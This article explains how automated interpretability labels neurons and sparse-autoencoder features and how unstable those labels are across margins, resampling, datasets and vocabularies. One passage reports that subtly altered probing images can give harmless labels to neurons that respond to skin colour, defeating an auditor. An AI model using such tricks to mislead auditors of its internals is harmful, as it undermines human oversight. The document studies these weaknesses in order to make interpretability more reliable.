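# Uncertain labels and rival descriptions in automated explanations of neurons and features

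## How does a neuron or feature get its label, and what happens to the runner-up?

Automated interpretability uses software, usually another AI model, to label the internal parts of a neural network with short descriptions in ordinary language, such as "dog" or "legal clauses". A large network has hundreds of thousands of such parts, sometimes millions, which is too many for people to study one at a time. Most methods publish a single label for each part, the one that scored best in an explicit or implied comparison of many possible descriptions. Someone reading the label normally can't tell whether it scored much better than the runner-up or only slightly better.

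### Neurons, features and what they respond to

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A neuron is one unit in one of those layers. For each input it computes a number, its activation, and researchers say that it fires when this number exceeds a threshold, which varies between studies. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron in a language model as firing whenever its activation is positive, while researchers who study images often consider only the top few percent of activations or fewer. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate activation at each token. In many image networks, a neuron has an activation for each region of the picture, and researchers often average these into one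 number per image.

Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they have to store concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. To separate these combinations, researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of one layer of the first. Its encoder converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*). Each position in the list is a feature. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were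 active at once, though one of the SAEs had 131,000 features in total. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to one concept, but some still respond to several.

For labelling purposes, a neuron and a feature are both functions that take an input and return a number. To label one, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the activations. The labelling procedure uses no other evidence about the unit, so it has no evidence of how the unit responds to a concept that appears in none of the inputs.

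### Choosing from a list

One way to get a label is to fix a list of concepts in advance, the candidate vocabulary, and score every entry against the recorded activations. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the whole family of such methods as one formula:

ĉ = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c; D)

Here f is the neuron or feature, C is the candidate vocabulary, D is the probing dataset, and sim is some measure of how closely the presence of concept c tracks the activations of f. "Argmax" selects the candidate with the highest score. The formula returns only this winning label and drops everything else, including the runner-up and the margin, which is the winning label's score minus the runner-up's.

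*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for labelling units. The researchers assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations. They enlarged the unit's activation maps to the size of the images and treated the regions above that level as the unit's outline. Then they compared this outline with the human one for each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels inside both outlines divided by the number inside at least one, with both totals taken over the dataset. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

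Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. Such a low threshold makes sense because a unit's outline covers only about half a percent of all locations. If a concept fills a tenth of the pixels, the IoU can reach at most about 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside the concept.

A unit could meet this threshold for several concepts. Bau and colleagues noted this and kept the top-ranked label "for the purpose of our analysis". One label per unit suited that analysis, which counted the distinct concepts a layer had detectors for, but it is less suited to finding out what a particular unit does. *CoSy* (2024), a later work on evaluating such labels, lists the restriction to single concepts among the method's constraints. The top-ranked label was not always a good description, either. For units that people had found interpretable, raters accepted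 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels written by humans. The shortfall in the first layer came partly from the vocabulary, which had too few colours and textures to describe what those units did.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without expensive pixel-level annotation. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which converts both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting phrase get similar lists. First, CLIP rates every word in the vocabulary against every probing image, which gives a column of ratings for each word. Next, the researchers run the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each image, which gives one more column. The neuron's label is the word whose column is closest to the neuron's column.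 The method works with any set of images and any list of words, and the researchers usually used the 20,000 most common English words.

Which word counts as closest depends on how similarity is measured. Oikarinen and Weng tried four measures and reported that the choice had a large effect. Plain cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images on which the neuron hardly activates. The measure they settled on, SoftWPMI, takes the log probability of the word given the images that activate the neuron most, and subtracts λ times the log probability of the word in general. The subtraction penalises words that would suit almost any picture. The researcher picks λ before looking at the neuron, and a larger λ favours rarer words, so this choice partly determines whether the label is general or specific.

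CLIP-Dissect is still in use. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for image neurons, uses it as a baseline, and *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) applied it to four vision transformers with 113,305 probing images and the same 20,000 words. The study kept one word and one similarity score for each neuron, then discarded every neuron that scored below its layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in each layer. This filter is a reasonable way to remove labels that fit badly, but it ignores the runner-up's score, so it doesn't remove labels that fit well and barely beat an alternative.

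### Having a language model write the label

No list contains everything a network might respond to, so the alternative is to show a language model some inputs on which the unit fires and ask what they have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons of the relevant kind. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure in detail. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. They gave these to GPT-4, the explainer, with the activation written beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

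GPT-4 then tested its description in a separate call. It received the description and new text, but not the activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 means perfect agreement up to scale and 0 means none. Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

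These figures are old, but simulation is still used. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes it as one of four scores, with Google's Gemini Flash predicting activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and *LINE* includes a version for images. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the scorer's skill at guessing patterns as much as the quality of the description, a weakness that a better scorer does not remove.

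Simulation is also slow, and there are millions of SAE features to score. Paulo and colleagues proposed faster tests that require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads a description and a whole excerpt and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens where the feature fires. A description with the right words but without the context in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no tests suit SAE features because a feature is typically inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so a description mainly needs to capture when it fires at all.

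One of their features fired on phrases such as "quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "will return to". Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding a qualification about return and reversal. A person might have written "going back", but the pipeline cannot show which description is better because it generated only one of them. Choosing a label from a fixed vocabulary produces a runner-up with a score, even if it is later discarded, whereas a free-text explainer may never generate a runner-up, and the rivals are all the other sentences the model could have produced.

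### A neuron with two labels

An invented example shows how much can depend on the score. Suppose the probing dataset has 10,000 images, of which 900 show pets, including 600 that show dogs. A neuron fires on 500 images, of which 315 show pets, including 250 that show dogs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reads a label strictly, as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. Precision measures the "only" part, as the share of images activating the neuron that show the concept. Recall measures the "all" part, as the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. (Some papers swap the names. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat the concept as predicting the neuron's activation, rather than the reverse, so their "recall" is precision here.) Both kinds of failure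 lower IoU. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | "dog" | "pet" | Winning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 250 / 850 = 0.294 | 315 / 1,085 = 0.290 | dog |
| Precision | 250 / 500 = 0.50 | 315 / 500 = 0.63 | pet |
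| Recall | 250 / 600 = 0.42 | 315 / 900 = 0.35 | dog |
| AUROC (firing as on or off, ties count half) | 0.695 | 0.665 | dog |
| Correlation (firing as on or off) | 0.425 | 0.433 | pet |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.923 | dog |

Under IoU the published label is "dog", by a margin of 0.004. If 319 of the 500 firings had shown pets instead of 315, with everything else the same, the label would have been "pet". Under precision or correlation it is already "pet". The disagreement between IoU and correlation is the harder one to dismiss, because both are among the five measures, out of 18, that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' basic checks. Accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, is a poor choice here because the neuron does not fire on 9,500 images. The label "unicorn", which applies to none of the images, would therefore score 0.95, higher than either "dog" or "pet".

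Oikarinen and colleagues give a smaller example. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on exactly the first three. "Pet" and "animal" have the same precision, since both cover all the firings, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same recall. IoU identifies the right label, giving "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. This neuron matches one concept perfectly, whereas the neuron with 500 firings matches neither of its labels well. When every candidate label is wrong on some inputs, the scores differ in which errors they penalize more.

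The raw counts are more informative than either "dog" or "pet". The neuron fires on 42% of dogs, 22% of the other pets (65 of 300) and 2% of everything else (185 of 9,100). A fair summary would be something like "pets, especially dogs", with a warning that more than a third of the firings involve no pet, which a reader wouldn't expect from either label.

### Rivals of different kinds

A margin of 0.004 looks like a near tie, but what follows from a near tie depends on how the two descriptions are related.

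Sometimes the top label and the runner-up are synonyms. If "dog" narrowly beats "canine", it doesn't matter which one wins. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built Broden, so this rarely happens there, but a raw list of English words may contain both. A synonym in second place can hide the closest label with a different meaning. "Wolf" might be third, and someone relying on the label would want to know the gap between "dog" and "wolf".

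"Dog" is a narrower term than "pet". Every dog image fits both labels, so only images of other pets can distinguish them, and the example has just 300 of these among 10,000 images. A small margin between the two labels leaves open how broad the label should be, but either way the neuron has something to do with domestic animals. Whether breadth matters depends on how the label is used. Someone relying on the label "dog" to predict the neuron's activations would expect none on images of cats.

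Close scores are more worrying when the two labels name different concepts that tend to occur together. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity, a sign of pneumonia, but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most of the pneumonia cases come from that hospital, the two descriptions will pick out nearly the same images and get nearly the same score, even though they have very different implications for a doctor. A small margin here means that the probing dataset contains few images with opacity or markings but not both, and a larger sample with the same mix would leave the scores just as close. Network Dissection includes a mild real case, a unit that the algorithm labelled "crosswalk" and a person had labelled "horizontal lines". Pictures of window blinds might show which label fits better, since they contain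 horizontal lines but no crosswalk.

Some units have two unrelated triggers. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. If the two are about equally common, their labels will have similar scores because both are partly right, not because the evidence is uncertain, and more data will not separate them. A wide margin doesn't show that the top label is complete, since the corpus could just mention Los Angeles far more often.

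Finally, the vocabulary may contain no word that fits. Suppose the two best candidates have IoU scores of 0.031 and 0.027. The margin is again 0.004, and argmax still returns a word, but both scores fall below Bau and colleagues' threshold, so their order matters little. Poor fits are common. Lee and colleagues measured an average simulation score of only about 0.12 for randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and a GPT-3.5 model simulating. A free-text explainer will also produce a fluent sentence about a neuron that has no simple description, or about one that represents a concept people have no word for, as OpenAI suggested some might.

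### What a margin can and cannot show

The most careful recent study of margins comes from outside interpretability. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. It separates the question of whether the first-ranked candidate is correct from the question of whether any candidate on the list is correct. People often use the same number to answer both.

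In their argument, each candidate's score is the sum of a level shared by every candidate for that patient and a part specific to the candidate. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the leader's cancels the shared level. This helps with the first question if the shared level is mostly noise, for instance because patients with longer records get higher scores for every candidate. But it makes the second question harder to answer, because the shared level may be the only sign that the list suits the patient at all.

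The measurements mostly support this. Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use, ranked the right answer first in 13.3% of 939 ultra-rare cases when it worked from symptoms alone. Among the tenth of cases with the widest margins, it was right in 29.0%. The top score was useless for picking out a more accurate tenth because so many cases tied. But when Jiang and colleagues then hid some of the relevant documents in a document search task, so that certain queries had no right answer, the margin was the worst of three signals for detecting those queries.

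They also say that a margin is meaningful only when one predictor scores a common set of candidates and the top two are distinct alternatives on a common scale. They did not test neuron labels, so applying this condition to labels is an analogy, with units in place of patients and descriptions in place of diseases, but it seems to carry over. Synonyms are not distinct alternatives, and even labels with different meanings may not compete, since "dog" and "pet" can both be true of the same image, and "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" can both be true of the same feature. Lung opacity and hospital markings come closest to competing diagnoses, so the margin between them comes closest to measuring confidence in the label, though only for the inputs in the probing dataset. When no candidate fits, the margin doesn't show it, because subtracting one score from the other removes their absolute level. A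 free-text explainer has no common candidate set, and Jiang and colleagues observe that when a generator produces several answers, the two best are usually the same string, which leaves no runner-up.

Margins also need a common scale, because two scores can rank candidates identically and still give different margins. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks candidates in the same order as IoU, because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Yet the margin between "dog" and "pet" is 0.0038 in IoU and 0.0045 in F1. That difference is trivial, but in one diagnostic tool that reports the same ranking in two units, Jiang and colleagues found that changing the unit turned the margin from a slightly better guide to correctness than the top score into a much worse one. They also proved that one cannot tell from the scores alone whether the margin or the top score will be the better guide.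 That takes cases with known answers, which for neurons exist mainly in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a named class. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on such neurons. Neurons in earlier layers, which are the ones that need labels, have no class names to check against.

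## Does the label survive a different sample of inputs?

Every score in a labelling procedure depends on the probing dataset, and researchers rarely have a strong reason to prefer one dataset to another. A different dataset might contain other kinds of text or pictures, or it might contain the same kinds and differ only by chance, as two opinion polls of the same country do. Either difference can change which label scores highest, but statistical theory provides a bound only for the effect of chance.

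### Song titles, dates and novels

The best-known warning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked what songs such as "Mad World" mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the top sentences from novels, people pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

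Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a marker token in front of each sentence, and the researchers represented the sentence by the last layer's 768 activations at that token. They picked 25 neurons at random, along with 33 random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons, and collected the top ten sentences for each. As a baseline, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators read each set without knowing whether it was random and noted any property that the sentences shared.

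Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. In another 38% of the sets of random sentences, only one annotator found a pattern. People do see patterns in unrelated sentences, but far too rarely to explain the result for neurons. However, the pattern for a neuron depended on the corpus. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The precision of this average is unclear, because the published breakdown covers only 25 sets for neurons, one per neuron, so the average presumably rests on further annotations.

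Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction in one corpus are often close together and about the same subject. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, and it means that a readable pattern among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence about what the neuron represents. The third proposed cause is annotator error.

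Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, though chance would produce almost none.

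Later work on BERT gives another reason to distrust top-activating text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for artificial inputs that would activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Across 924 neurons, these inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, against 1.3 for the most activating single word. Single words therefore cover only a small part of a neuron's range, although the artificial inputs are far from any real word and BERT would not receive them in normal use. It's uncertain how far either result carries over to SAE features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, those features' scores vary strongly between corpora and random draws, while their explanations stay similar by embedding measures.

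### Labelling as learning in reverse

Labels can differ between two random samples from the same source, as well as between corpora as different as Quora and novels. Yan and colleagues worked out limits on how much they can differ between such samples by treating labelling as the reverse of machine learning. In training, an algorithm searches for a network that matches human-supplied labels on a training set, whereas in labelling it searches for a concept that matches a neuron in a fixed network on a probing dataset. Both searches pick the candidate that does best on a finite sample, so part of its lead may be due to chance. Learning theory already has tools for bounding how large that part can be.

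Let sim(f, c; D) be the score of concept c on the probing dataset D, as before, and let sim(f, c) be the score it would get over the whole population of inputs. Suppose that the vocabulary C is finite and that the inputs in D are independent random draws from the population. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

|sim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ / |C|)

Here |C| is the number of candidates, and r(δ) is a half-width chosen so that one candidate's score differs from its true value by more than r(δ) with probability at most δ. Dividing δ by |C| is necessary because each extra candidate is another chance for a misleading score. If each candidate's score has at most a δ/|C| chance of being off by more than r(δ/|C|), the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most δ.

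The winning label's population score is therefore at most 2r below the best candidate's, since the winner's sample score can be r too high and the best candidate's r too low. Yan and colleagues call this a guarantee of faithfulness, but it applies only to the score, and the best candidate may itself be a poor fit.

The half-width depends on the score. For accuracy it is

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of inputs. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value. For precision, recall and IoU, Yan and colleagues use the same formula but count only the inputs in the score's denominator. (One of their tables defines these quantities as shares of the dataset, but their derivation uses counts, which must be right. Shares would put the IoU half-width for "dog" at 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.) For AUROC, n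 becomes nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that show the concept.

The neuron from the earlier example fired on 500 of 10,000 images. With δ at 0.05, the half-widths for "dog" are as follows.

| Score | Effective number of images | Half-width, 1 candidate | Half-width, 1,000 candidates | Gap between "dog" and "pet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| IoU | 850 | 0.047 | 0.079 | 0.004 |
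| Recall | 600 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.067 |
| AUROC | 564 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| Precision | 500 | 0.061 | 0.103 | 0.130 (for "pet") |

Under IoU, the half-width is about 12 times the lead of "dog" over "pet" even if "dog" is the only candidate, and about 20 times the lead with 1,000 candidates. Vocabulary size has a modest effect because it enters through a logarithm. The 20,000 words CLIP-Dissect normally uses would raise the half-width only to 0.089. The number of images matters more, but halving the half-width takes four times as many. With 1,000 candidates, bringing 2r below the lead would take about 17 million images.

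That figure is far too pessimistic for a comparison of two particular labels. The bound allows for the score for "dog" being too high while the score for "pet" is too low, but both scores come from the same images, and the labels disagree on only 300 of them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not account for relations between concepts. A paired comparison, which estimates the error of the difference directly, is tighter. By the usual large-sample approximation, the difference in IoU has a standard error of about 0.010, which gives a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.023. Zero is well inside that interval, so 10,000 images are still too few to show which label scores higher, but about 250,000 in the same proportions would be enough. The calculation applies to a pair chosen in advance, and the interval would have to be wider for a pair picked because it came top among 1,000 candidates.

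Rare concepts are harder to score because few images contain them. If a concept appears in one image per thousand, a dataset of 10,000 contains about ten examples, and the half-width for recall is 0.43 even with a single candidate. Yan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known probabilities, drawing 1,000 datasets for each setting. For a concept present in 5% of inputs, accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUROC, and then by IoU, precision and recall, which were close together. For a concept present in 0.1%, AUROC and recall did much worse than IoU and precision, whose denominators include all the inputs on which the neuron fires.

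Yan and colleagues suggest choosing a score partly by how fast it settles. Relying on speed alone is risky, because accuracy settled fastest in both settings, yet it ranks "unicorn" above "dog". IoU has a milder version of this problem. In the rare-concept simulation, the neuron fires on 90% of the inputs that show the concept, but nearly all its firings occur on other inputs, so the true IoU is only 0.018. Estimating that value with little sampling error does little to identify the concept.

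### Resampling the images

The bounds are loose partly because they hold for any neuron. Yan and colleagues also propose measuring how stable a particular neuron's label is with the bootstrap, a standard method that treats the sample as if it were the population.

The procedure draws images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images appear in it several times, and about 37% of the originals don't appear at all. The procedure then runs the labelling method on this resample and records the winning label as one vote. After 100 resamples, it ranks the labels by votes and adds them to a set, starting with the most common, until the set accounts for at least 95 votes. This set is called the prediction set, and a label's vote share is the fraction of the 100 votes it receives.

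In the dog and pet example, the number of firings on pets other than dogs typically changes by about eight from one resample to the next. A rise of half that size would make "pet" the winner. The paired calculation gives "dog" about 65 wins in 100 resamples and "pet" about 35, assuming no third candidate comes close. The prediction set would therefore contain both, but users would still need to be told that the two labels overlap.

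On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the winning label received an average of 66.9% of the votes with CLIP-Dissect and 79.2% with Network Dissection. So with CLIP-Dissect, about a third of the resamples produced a label other than the one a researcher would normally publish. It took an average of 3.11 labels to cover 90% of the votes with CLIP-Dissect and 2.08 with Network Dissection. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection was more stable because it uses the location of a concept within each image. Its winning label averaged 91.3% of the votes on a vision transformer, but on another network, ConvNeXt-Base, it was less stable than CLIP-Dissect, averaging 27.8% against 53.7%.

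A vote share counts any change of wording as a different label. If the votes split between "dog" and "canine", the share is low even though the meaning is stable, and the averages don't separate such cases from real disagreements. A high share can also mislead. In the imagined chest X-ray model, every resample would preserve the overlap between lung opacity and the hospital's markings, so "lung opacity" could get all 100 votes even if the neuron responded only to the markings.

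The procedure takes less time than 100 full runs would, because the network has to process each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base and a vocabulary of 1,198 concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds and the bootstrap added 65. With 20,000 words, those times rose to 278 and 349 seconds. For methods that choose from a fixed list, there is little practical reason to publish a label without its vote share.

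### Does the prediction set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also give a theorem about how often the prediction set contains the right label. It explicitly assumes that the right label is in the vocabulary and that its population score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a fixed gap, Δ. They derive p, an upper limit on the chance that a wrong label scores highest on a single dataset, by solving r(p / |C|) = Δ/2.

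The second assumption leaves out the cases where a prediction set would be most useful. With 1,000 candidates and an IoU denominator of 850 images, as for "dog", the formula gives p below 1 only if Δ exceeds about 0.13. With two candidates and a gap of 0.004, it gives p ≈ 4, which is too large to be a probability. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the dog and pet neuron, even if "dog" really is the better label in the population.

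The formula for coverage also needs correcting. Yan and colleagues print one version in the main text and another in the appendix, and neither follows from the argument. Suppose there are K resamples and the set holds at least t votes. If the right label is missing from the set, all of its votes are among the K − t or fewer left outside, so at least t resamples must have produced a wrong label. If the resamples are independent and each is wrong with probability at most p, the chance that the set contains the right label is at least

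Σ (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to t − 1

This is the probability of fewer than t errors. With K = 100 and t = 95, the sum runs up to 94 errors. The main-text version stops at 4 errors when the set holds exactly 95 votes. It is still a valid lower bound, but a loose one. For p = 0.05 it gives 0.44, while the corrected sum is almost exactly 1. If all 100 resamples agree on one label, the main-text sum has no terms and gives no guarantee. The appendix version swaps p and 1 − p, so the guaranteed coverage rises as the labelling method gets worse, from near 0 when p is small towards 1 as p approaches 1. Yan and colleagues have posted one version of the paper, dated 19 December 2025, and their project page restates the assumptions without mentioning a correction.

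Even the corrected formula overstates coverage. For p = 0.9 it gives 94% coverage, although nine in ten resamples may be wrong. This would be correct if the resamples were independent, because the right label would still get about ten votes and the set leaves out at most five votes. But the resamples all come from one probing dataset. If that dataset happens to contain an unusual number of cats that make the neuron fire, most of the resamples will too. In the extreme case, a fraction p of datasets are misleading, and every resample of a misleading dataset gives the wrong label. The right label is then missing from the set with probability p, however many resamples the researcher draws.

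If the resamples are not independent, a weaker guarantee still holds. If each resample is wrong with probability at most p, the average number of errors is at most pK, so the chance of t or more errors is at most pK/t. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − pK/t, or about 1 − 1.05p for 95 votes out of 100. This bound requires p to be the error rate of a resample, but Yan and colleagues derive p for a fresh draw from the population. A resample adds its own sampling error to that of the original dataset, so its error rate may be higher. The vote shares describe how easily the winner changes, but a set with 95% of the votes does not have a 95% chance of containing the right label.

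### Labels from two image collections

Resampling keeps the probing dataset's mix of images roughly constant, but that mix often depends on what people happen to have annotated. Broden, the dataset made for Network Dissection, combines several older collections. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two of these collections separately, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to label neurons in the second-to-last layer of a scene-classification network.

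For 123 neurons, the winning label passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 on both collections. The number of these neurons that got very different labels from the two collections is given as 60 in the main text but 69 in the appendix, which lists them all. Slides by Ramaswamy (2023), also titled *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, give the share as 56%, which matches the appendix's count. One neuron was "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. Another went from "tent", with an IoU of 0.042, to "bus", with an IoU of 0.279.

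Part of the difference comes from the vocabulary. ADE20k uses the names "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane", so changing the images also changed the available words. This weakens the researchers' argument that polysemantic neurons do not explain the result, which rests on only 7 of the 69 neurons scoring above 0.04 for both of their labels. Pascal gave 13 of the 69 the label "bus" or "airplane", and all 13 score zero for that word on ADE20k, probably because the name was missing there. Some of these neurons may respond to both tents and buses. Other pairs of labels, such as "car" and "bus" or "sea" and "boat", are more closely related than "very different" suggests.

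The 56% share therefore probably overestimates the effect of the images alone. Still, with Network Dissection on ResNet-50, only about 21% of bootstrap votes went to something other than the winning label, and that figure includes trivial changes of wording. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that switching collections can change labels more than resampling reveals. The collections clearly differ, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

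Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they propose a rough test of resemblance. They retrained the network's final layer on each of two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to reproduce the original network's predictions, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the original's predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k resembles the training data more, but neither dataset resembles it closely. Labels from a probing dataset that resembles the training data are useful mainly for similar inputs. Someone who wants to predict a neuron's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would need to include some of them in the probing dataset.

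### Noise in the images

A label can change even when the probing dataset keeps the same pictures. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the pixels and labelled the neurons again. They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a method that writes a free-text description of the images that activate a neuron most. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, is invisible to a person. Adding it to every probing image changed about 6% of Network Dissection labels and 29% of MILAN descriptions in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, another scene classifier. Raising the standard deviation to 0.05 changed 18% and 42%.

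The two methods' figures aren't directly comparable. A Network Dissection label counted as changed if the word was different. A MILAN description counted as changed if its similarity to the old one, measured automatically, fell below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off by judging 500 pairs themselves and choosing the point at which the number of real changes missed equalled the number of rewordings counted as changes, so some of the 29% will be rewordings.

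Network Dissection's labels were more stable in earlier layers. Noise of 0.02 changed about 1% of labels one block earlier and none in the block before that. The kind of noise also mattered. At 0.05, noise that moved every pixel up or down by a fixed amount changed 42% of the labels in the last layer, while ordinary Gaussian noise changed 18%. Srivastava and colleagues did not report margins, so their results can't confirm that labels flipped under such small changes because of near ties, though that would be the natural explanation.

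Deliberate changes to fewer than 10% of the images changed over 80% of Network Dissection labels in the higher layers, far more than random changes did. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of an auditor who uses probing images supplied by a vision model's developer to check the model for neurons that respond to skin colour. A developer who wanted to hide such neurons could alter the images so that the neurons get harmless labels, and the auditor would see nothing wrong with the images.

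## Does the label survive a different candidate vocabulary?

When the candidate vocabulary has no word for what a neuron responds to, argmax still returns the nearest concept on the list, and the published label looks the same as one that fits. Changing the list can therefore change the label even when the network, the images and the score stay the same.

### When the right word is missing

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image representations and named each feature after the English word whose CLIP vector was most similar to the feature's decoder vector. This comparison uses no probing images, so the effect of the word list is easy to isolate. With a list of the 20,000 most common English words, two different features were both named "bridge". Deleting that word changed their names to "prague" and "lisbon"; Prague has a prominent arch bridge and Lisbon a prominent suspension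 bridge. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list changed the names to those terms. Someone who saw only the label "prague" would probably think the feature represented a city.

A low similarity score for the winning label can indicate a poor match. *VASAE* (2026), a method that names SAE features after the nearest token in a fixed vocabulary, reports the similarity next to each name. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) assigns no label if the best similarity falls below a threshold. Both practices should help, since names with higher similarity tended to be more accurate in *Discover-then-Name*.

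A wrong label can pass a threshold if the candidate vocabulary includes a related concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe a unit that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, just above the usual threshold of 0.04. The unit actually responds to many kinds of sports ground, including tennis courts and baseball fields. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used ADE20k's everyday scenes to label neurons in a network that classifies bird species, and "pool table" reached an IoU of 0.328. Something in the network may respond to pictures of pool tables, but the label doesn't help predict how it responds to birds.

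A list can also lack fine distinctions. La Rosa and Gilpin used bird images to label the same network with two vocabularies, one of everyday objects from a standard dataset and one written for birds. They asked 100 people to rate the labels from these and other methods on a scale from 1 to 5. The everyday labels, such as "bird", scored higher on average for matching the highlighted parts of the images (3.83 against 3.32) but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). "Bird" is true of every image in the dataset, so it is hard to fault but doesn't help tell one neuron from another.

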